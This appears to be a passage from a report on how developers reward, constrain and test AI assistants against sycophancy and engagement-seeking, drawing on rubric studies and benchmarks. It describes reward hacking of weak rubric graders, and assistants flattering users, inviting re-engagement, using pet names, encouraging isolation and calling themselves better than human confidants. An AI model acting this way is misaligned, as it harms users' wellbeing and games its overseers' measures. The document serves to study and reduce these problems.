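A proper scoring rule pays a rater most, on average, when she reports her honest probability that a judgement is right. For example, a developer could pay $9 × (1 − (outcome − reported probability)²), where the outcome is 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, the rater expects $6.84 if she reports 0.6 and $5.40 if she reports 1. This rewards honesty but doesn't give her the ability to spot an error. Wen's readers earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, and the trained model still misled them.

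Preferences have no right answer, so raters can't be paid for accuracy. Economists have instead proposed charging people for the effect of their reports on others. In the example with answers A and B, the first rater's lie left the second worse off by 0.5. If the first rater had to pay that amount, her gain of 0.25 would become a net loss of 0.25. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that such payments are often impractical. The developer would have to express everyone's preferences in money, which gives richer raters more influence, and volunteers are unlikely to agree to pay for rating an answer.

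#### Identity checks and secrecy

Raising the cost of an account makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. X requires contributors to verify a phone number from a trusted provider, and Selvam and colleagues put the cost of this at about $3 a month per account. Stricter checks would cost a manipulator more, but they would also shut out honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to identify themselves.

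Publishing ratings involves a similar compromise. X releases its data after 48 hours. This helps manipulators estimate how the system will treat an account, but it also allowed outside researchers to study the weakness and help fix it. Companies that train assistants can keep their ratings private, which makes manipulation harder to plan but also prevents outsiders from finding out whether anyone has succeeded.

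## Written standards, combined rewards and release checks

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. A written standard affects an assistant only if the developer grades answers against it and gives those grades enough influence in training. The developer then has to test whether the finished model follows the standard.

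Written standards vary in detail. A constitution sets out general principles, such as honesty, and discusses how to weigh them. A behaviour specification, such as the Model Spec, describes how the assistant should act in particular situations. A rubric lists criteria for grading an answer. For a question about the maximum dose of paracetamol, a rubric might give 5 points for the right figure, 3 for warning that some cold remedies also contain the drug, and 2 for avoiding needless alarm. A calm answer with the right figure but no warning gets 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

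### Turning a constitution into a reward

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a rubric from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They used it to train three fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, in five steps.

1. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. The researchers revised the list over several passes.
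2. They kept 89 criteria, namely those on which answers in their experiments differed and those they planned to adjust.
3. The model they were about to train wrote answers to a set of prompts, scored them on each criterion, and ranked them with the constitution as its guide.
4. The researchers calculated the weights that best reproduced the rankings from the scores. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores.
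5. They changed selected weights by hand, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt in a separate set, and trained the model to imitate those answers.

Each criterion measures a single behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate criteria because the best value on a single scale from soft to harsh would lie in the middle, and a weighted sum can only favour one end.

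Praise for a poem may be sincere, so the grader scores sycophancy by checking whether the model's verdict changes when the researchers remove the user's opinion from the prompt. The usual sycophancy tests do much the same.

The fitted weights exposed a fault that an ordinary reward model would have hidden. Gemma ranked the answers using the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

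Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy and asked the trained models to rate pieces of writing that the user claimed to like or dislike. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score.

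A rubric can also block biases that none of its criteria could reward. In a second experiment, the researchers altered preference data on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models, while the rubric-based ones mostly did not. The rubric has a criterion on whether a response treats people differently by gender, but none that could reward recommending a particular job to a woman or a man.

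These experiments put little pressure on the reward, because the models learned from the best answers in a fixed set and could not search for new answers that would fool the grader. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would lead to reward hacking. They also point out that a developer has no direct control over any behaviour missing from the rubric.

### Criteria taken from raters' comments

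A developer can also derive criteria from raters' comments on answers. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of about 41,000 prompts, each with two answers and paragraph-length comments from up to three people per answer. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgements. For example, a complaint about uncommented code became "includes inline comments: no". The model had to quote the words that supported each judgement, and the researchers discarded judgements whose quotations didn't match the comment.

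They also dropped criteria that an answer only partly met, because "partly" could mean almost anything. Finally, they kept a criterion only if all the other people who had commented on the answer raised a similar point. The filters reduced about 1.2 million criteria to 100,000, mostly at this last step.

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict "yes" or "no" for a given answer and criterion. The reward is

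r = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which is 0 when the model is undecided and about 2.2 when it is 90 per cent sure of a "yes".

This model scored 76.3 per cent on JudgeBench, which mainly tests whether a reward model can identify the correct answer. A Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data scored 68.9 per cent. The lead was smaller on the researchers' own test of specific qualities such as clarity and relevance (91.6 against 89.5 per cent), and the Bradley–Terry model was slightly better at judging accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B using a slower version of the reward model, which reasons before it answers. Qwen's score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6.

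The reported tests don't measure flattery or dependence. If all three raters like flattery, that preference would also pass the agreement filter, perhaps as a criterion such as "encouraging tone".

### Errors in the grader and gaps in the rubric

Language models usually do the grading, so their biases affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three examples: favouring long answers, flattery, and answers that include claims about their own high quality.

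In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's errors from the rubric's omissions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) applying the rubrics in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. Three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

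With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria for which the model had just started receiving credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

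Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or accepted a vague remark on the right topic. In the paracetamol example, a grader might award the 3 points for "be careful with other medicines", which doesn't tell the reader that a cold remedy could cause an overdose.

Better grading did not solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong grader, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. The table shows how their ratings without the rubric changed on a seven-point scale.

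| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains the decline, since it is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it can go wrong. They haven't tested this by changing the balance. The judges were also language models, which may share preferences that people don't have.

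A similar imbalance could make an assistant more engaging by accident. Suppose a rubric gives points for acknowledging the user's feelings and for offering a next step, but takes none away for unearned praise or unwanted follow-up questions. Training would then favour more of all four. The developer would have to write the missing penalties, which requires anticipating what the model might do.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the rewards stayed comparable. Leaving out 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. The method only changes which of the listed criteria count at each step, so it cannot add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

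### Who writes the standard

Adjustable weights make a reward easier to correct but also easier to misuse. Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, then did the reverse. The trained models' political views shifted across a range comparable to that of existing models, even on topics absent from the training. Someone has to decide which criteria to include and how to weight them.

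In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public some say in a model's constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers collected guidelines for AI behaviour through a voting system and used the votes to select some of them. They grouped and rewrote these by hand as the constitution's principles, then trained a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as, or better than, one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

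The public had no control after the votes. According to the paper's list of contributions, its four lead researchers turned the public's input into the constitution, which involved making choices. For example, participants might vote for both "be kind" and "never hide bad news", and whoever rewrites the two guidelines affects which one prevails when they conflict.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a different objection, that selecting principles by vote is a form of majority rule. Suppose three-quarters of participants belong to one group, and a guideline has the support of 80 per cent of that group but only 16 per cent of everyone else. The guideline passes with 64 per cent support overall. A developer could apply the worst-off-group rule to guidelines instead of answers, which would give this guideline a score of 0.16.

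Public input on principles also doesn't settle how much weight each one gets. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy shows that the reward can contradict the written principles. If the public is to have a say in the result, people probably need to judge trade-offs as well as principles, for example by choosing between a frank answer and a comforting one.

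### Weights and constraints

A developer who has several scores for each answer must combine them. For example, answer A might score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on approval, while answer B scores 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.95 on approval.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on approval | 0.72 | 0.565 | A |
| Weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on approval | 0.54 | 0.73 | B |
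| Helpfulness must be at least 0.6 | passes | fails | A |

If the weights add up to one, B wins when the weight on helpfulness falls below about 0.57. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer doubled every approval score and kept the first pair of weights, B would win by 0.85 to 0.81. With the floor, A wins whatever the weights are, because approval can't make up for B's low helpfulness. Meta's researchers suggested a floor of this kind after their experiment with weighted heart reactions.

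#### Limits on the average

Constrained training usually applies its limit to the average, not to each answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as learning a reward model from people's choices about helpfulness and a separate cost model from their choices about harm. The method then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a cap.

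A floor on average helpfulness permits much more than a floor on every answer. Suppose a developer maximises approval while requiring average helpfulness of 0.6. The policy with the highest approval gives A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Most users then receive B, which a floor on every answer would have excluded.

The problem is worse when the bad answers all go to the same people. A model that encouraged harm only among a susceptible 2 per cent of users, like those in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, could stay under a cap on average harm. Two later variants of Safe RLHF address different parts of the problem. One requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the safety constraint, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. A developer that can identify different types of user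 could also set a separate cap for each.

#### How training enforces a limit

The usual method attaches an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each limit. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the developer fixes the weights on goals that can be traded against one another, while training raises a limit's multiplier when the model breaks that limit.

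In the example, the policy maximises approval + λ × helpfulness, where λ is the multiplier. The multiplier starts at zero. After each round, it rises by the amount helpfulness is below the floor of 0.6, or falls by the amount helpfulness is above it. The policy first chooses B, which is 0.2 below the floor, so λ rises by 0.2 each round. After seven rounds λ reaches 1.4, and the policy switches to A, which now scores 1.56 against 1.51 for B. A is 0.3 above the floor, so λ drops to 1.1 and the policy returns to B. A KL penalty would make these swings gentler, but the policy can still be well above or below the floor at any moment.

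*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the method because its guarantee applies to an average over the policies that training passes through, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model in this way. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the cap. In the example, a penalty of more than 1.3 per point of shortfall would make the policy meet the floor. The floor would still apply to the average, so the policy could keep giving B 60 per cent of the time.

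#### Whether constraints limit reward hacking

A constraint prevents a high score on one measure from offsetting a low score on another, but it doesn't make either measure more accurate. If a weak grader scores helpfulness, a policy could reach the minimum helpfulness score with vague answers like those Mahmoud's graders accepted. The mathematical guarantees of constrained training apply only to the measured cost, so they aren't evidence that constrained training limits reward hacking.

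Another approach constrains the proxy reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a method by Moskovitz and others. The developer first trains a policy without a KL penalty. Comparing its proxy score with the score from a more trusted "gold" model shows the point beyond which a higher proxy score no longer means better answers. The developer then trains a new policy up to that point.

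The method directly addresses the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, but it requires a trusted measure, which developers lack for personal advice. Developers would also have to find the turning point again whenever the prompts or the model changed.

### Why release tests need separate measures

A measure used in training is a poor test of the result. Suppose 20 per cent of an assistant's answers are flattering, and a detector catches nine-tenths of them, or 18 per cent of all answers. The developer penalises the answers it catches. Training cuts detected flattery from 18 per cent of answers to 1, but undetected flattery grows from 2 per cent to 7. The true rate has therefore fallen only from 20 per cent to 8, and the developer would need a different test to find the flattery that the detector misses.

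Even a separate test loses its value if a developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly slows this down.

A test also has to influence the decision to release. In April 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but neither line of research had become part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so a model could pass them all and still harm well-meaning users by pleasing them.

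### Benchmarks for engagement-seeking and dependence

Several public benchmarks now test for this behaviour. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models, all now old, for manipulative design patterns. It found attempts to retain the user in 97 per cent of relevant conversations with Llama 3 70B, but sycophancy in only 13 per cent of cases across all models. A low sycophancy score therefore doesn't mean a model won't try to retain users. *INTIMA* (2025) bases its test of companionship behaviour on users' Reddit posts.

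#### EUDAIMONIA

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a standard for chatbots and then built a test from it. Psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners helped them draft the standard. It states that chatbots should be open about not being human, protect users' relationships with other people, and avoid prolonging use for its own sake. It also prohibits "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependence beyond what the user asked for.

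The test consists of 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT, and 3,147 checks for violations of the code. The researchers ran it on 26 models. Grok 3 violated the code in 67.3 per cent of checks, the highest rate of any model, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest at 13.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 28.6 per cent. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed around 60 per cent. Giving models more time to reason didn't reduce violations.

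These figures don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers included a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, so the test concentrates on difficult messages. It is more useful for comparing models, and the ranking hardly changed when a different company's model did the judging.

The researchers published the opening messages in May 2026, so later models could have trained on them. They therefore held back 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, had the two lowest violation rates on both sets, so their improvement went beyond memorising the public messages. Violation rates were higher in the longer conversations, so testing only first replies would have underestimated how often violations occur.

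#### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models with simulated users. Claude Sonnet 5 played teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results against 809 criteria. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of the conversations that tested for that. They differed from one another much more in how well they avoided harm than in how helpful they were.

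They did especially badly on behaviour that draws users closer to the assistant.

| Behaviour to avoid | Conversations in which models avoided it |
| --- | --- |
| Inviting further interaction | 1.7% |
| Pet names and terms of endearment | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Excessive flattery | 36.7% |

The first figure, 1.7 per cent, represents a single conversation, because each criterion had 60 (three scenarios, two age groups and ten models). The criterion covers messages that "may solicit re-engagement", so a strict judge might count an ordinary offer of further help. The simulated users also had instructions to persist, and reviewers thought that they put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 per cent of a sample of conversations. The results are therefore better evidence of how models behave when a user pushes them than of how often they behave that way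 unprompted.

One conversation shows how that pressure works. A simulated user complained that their sister had given unwanted advice when told about their stress at work. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first said that an AI's responses differ from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself "a much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". This conversation would have passed a test that checked only whether the assistant said it was an AI.

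The automated judge is reasonably reliable but far from perfect. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of outside experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. When Luna judged 240 conversations three times each, its verdict stayed the same for 82.5 per cent of them. The two highest overall scores also went to Luna itself and GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Both models may deserve their scores, but a developer who relies on this ranking should repeat it with judges from other companies.

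#### Conversation length and later regret

Conversation length is a bad target, but it can serve as a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied very heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. The link may run both ways, since attached users presumably talk longer anyway. But if a new version lengthens conversations, a developer has reason to read a sample of the longest ones before counting the increase as a success.

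Later judgement is the hardest of these measures to collect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes instructions for finding it in real conversations. The user must report having acted on the assistant's guidance, regret it, and connect the regret with the assistant's influence. If the woman who confronted her sister returned and wrote, "I should never have let you talk me into it," her message would count. "I'm so stupid" would not, because she isn't blaming the advice, and neither would regret about a friend's suggestion.

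Such strict rules make each case more convincing, but they miss people who never come back. A developer could still compare two versions of an assistant by their rates of reported regret if similar users return to both.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published standards both discourage sycophancy, and OpenAI made further promises after the GPT-4o failure. Outsiders can test whether released models behave accordingly, as EUDAIMONIA and ImpactBench did, but they can't tell from a model's answers how much weight its training gave to clicks, or whether the company chose that model over a less engaging candidate.

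A reward fitted under the guidance of a constitution can still favour what the constitution discourages, so publishing the constitution doesn't settle what the model was rewarded for. Stronger evidence would include a list of the reward signals, their approximate influence on the final model, and the results for the candidate models the company rejected. The company could show these to an independent auditor without publishing them, though the auditor would have to rely on the company's records.

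Huang and colleagues name the Nebraska legislature and the US Federal Trade Commission among the bodies that have also tried to reduce harm from chatbots' social behaviour, especially to children. The wording of a legal rule determines what evidence is needed to enforce it. Anyone with access to an app could test whether it breaks a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye. A ban on designing for dependence would be broader, but enforcing it would probably require the company's reward weights and release records. Like any short rubric, the narrower rule would leave gaps. An app could comply by replacing the guilt with hints that there is something still to tell, the tactic that kept people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.
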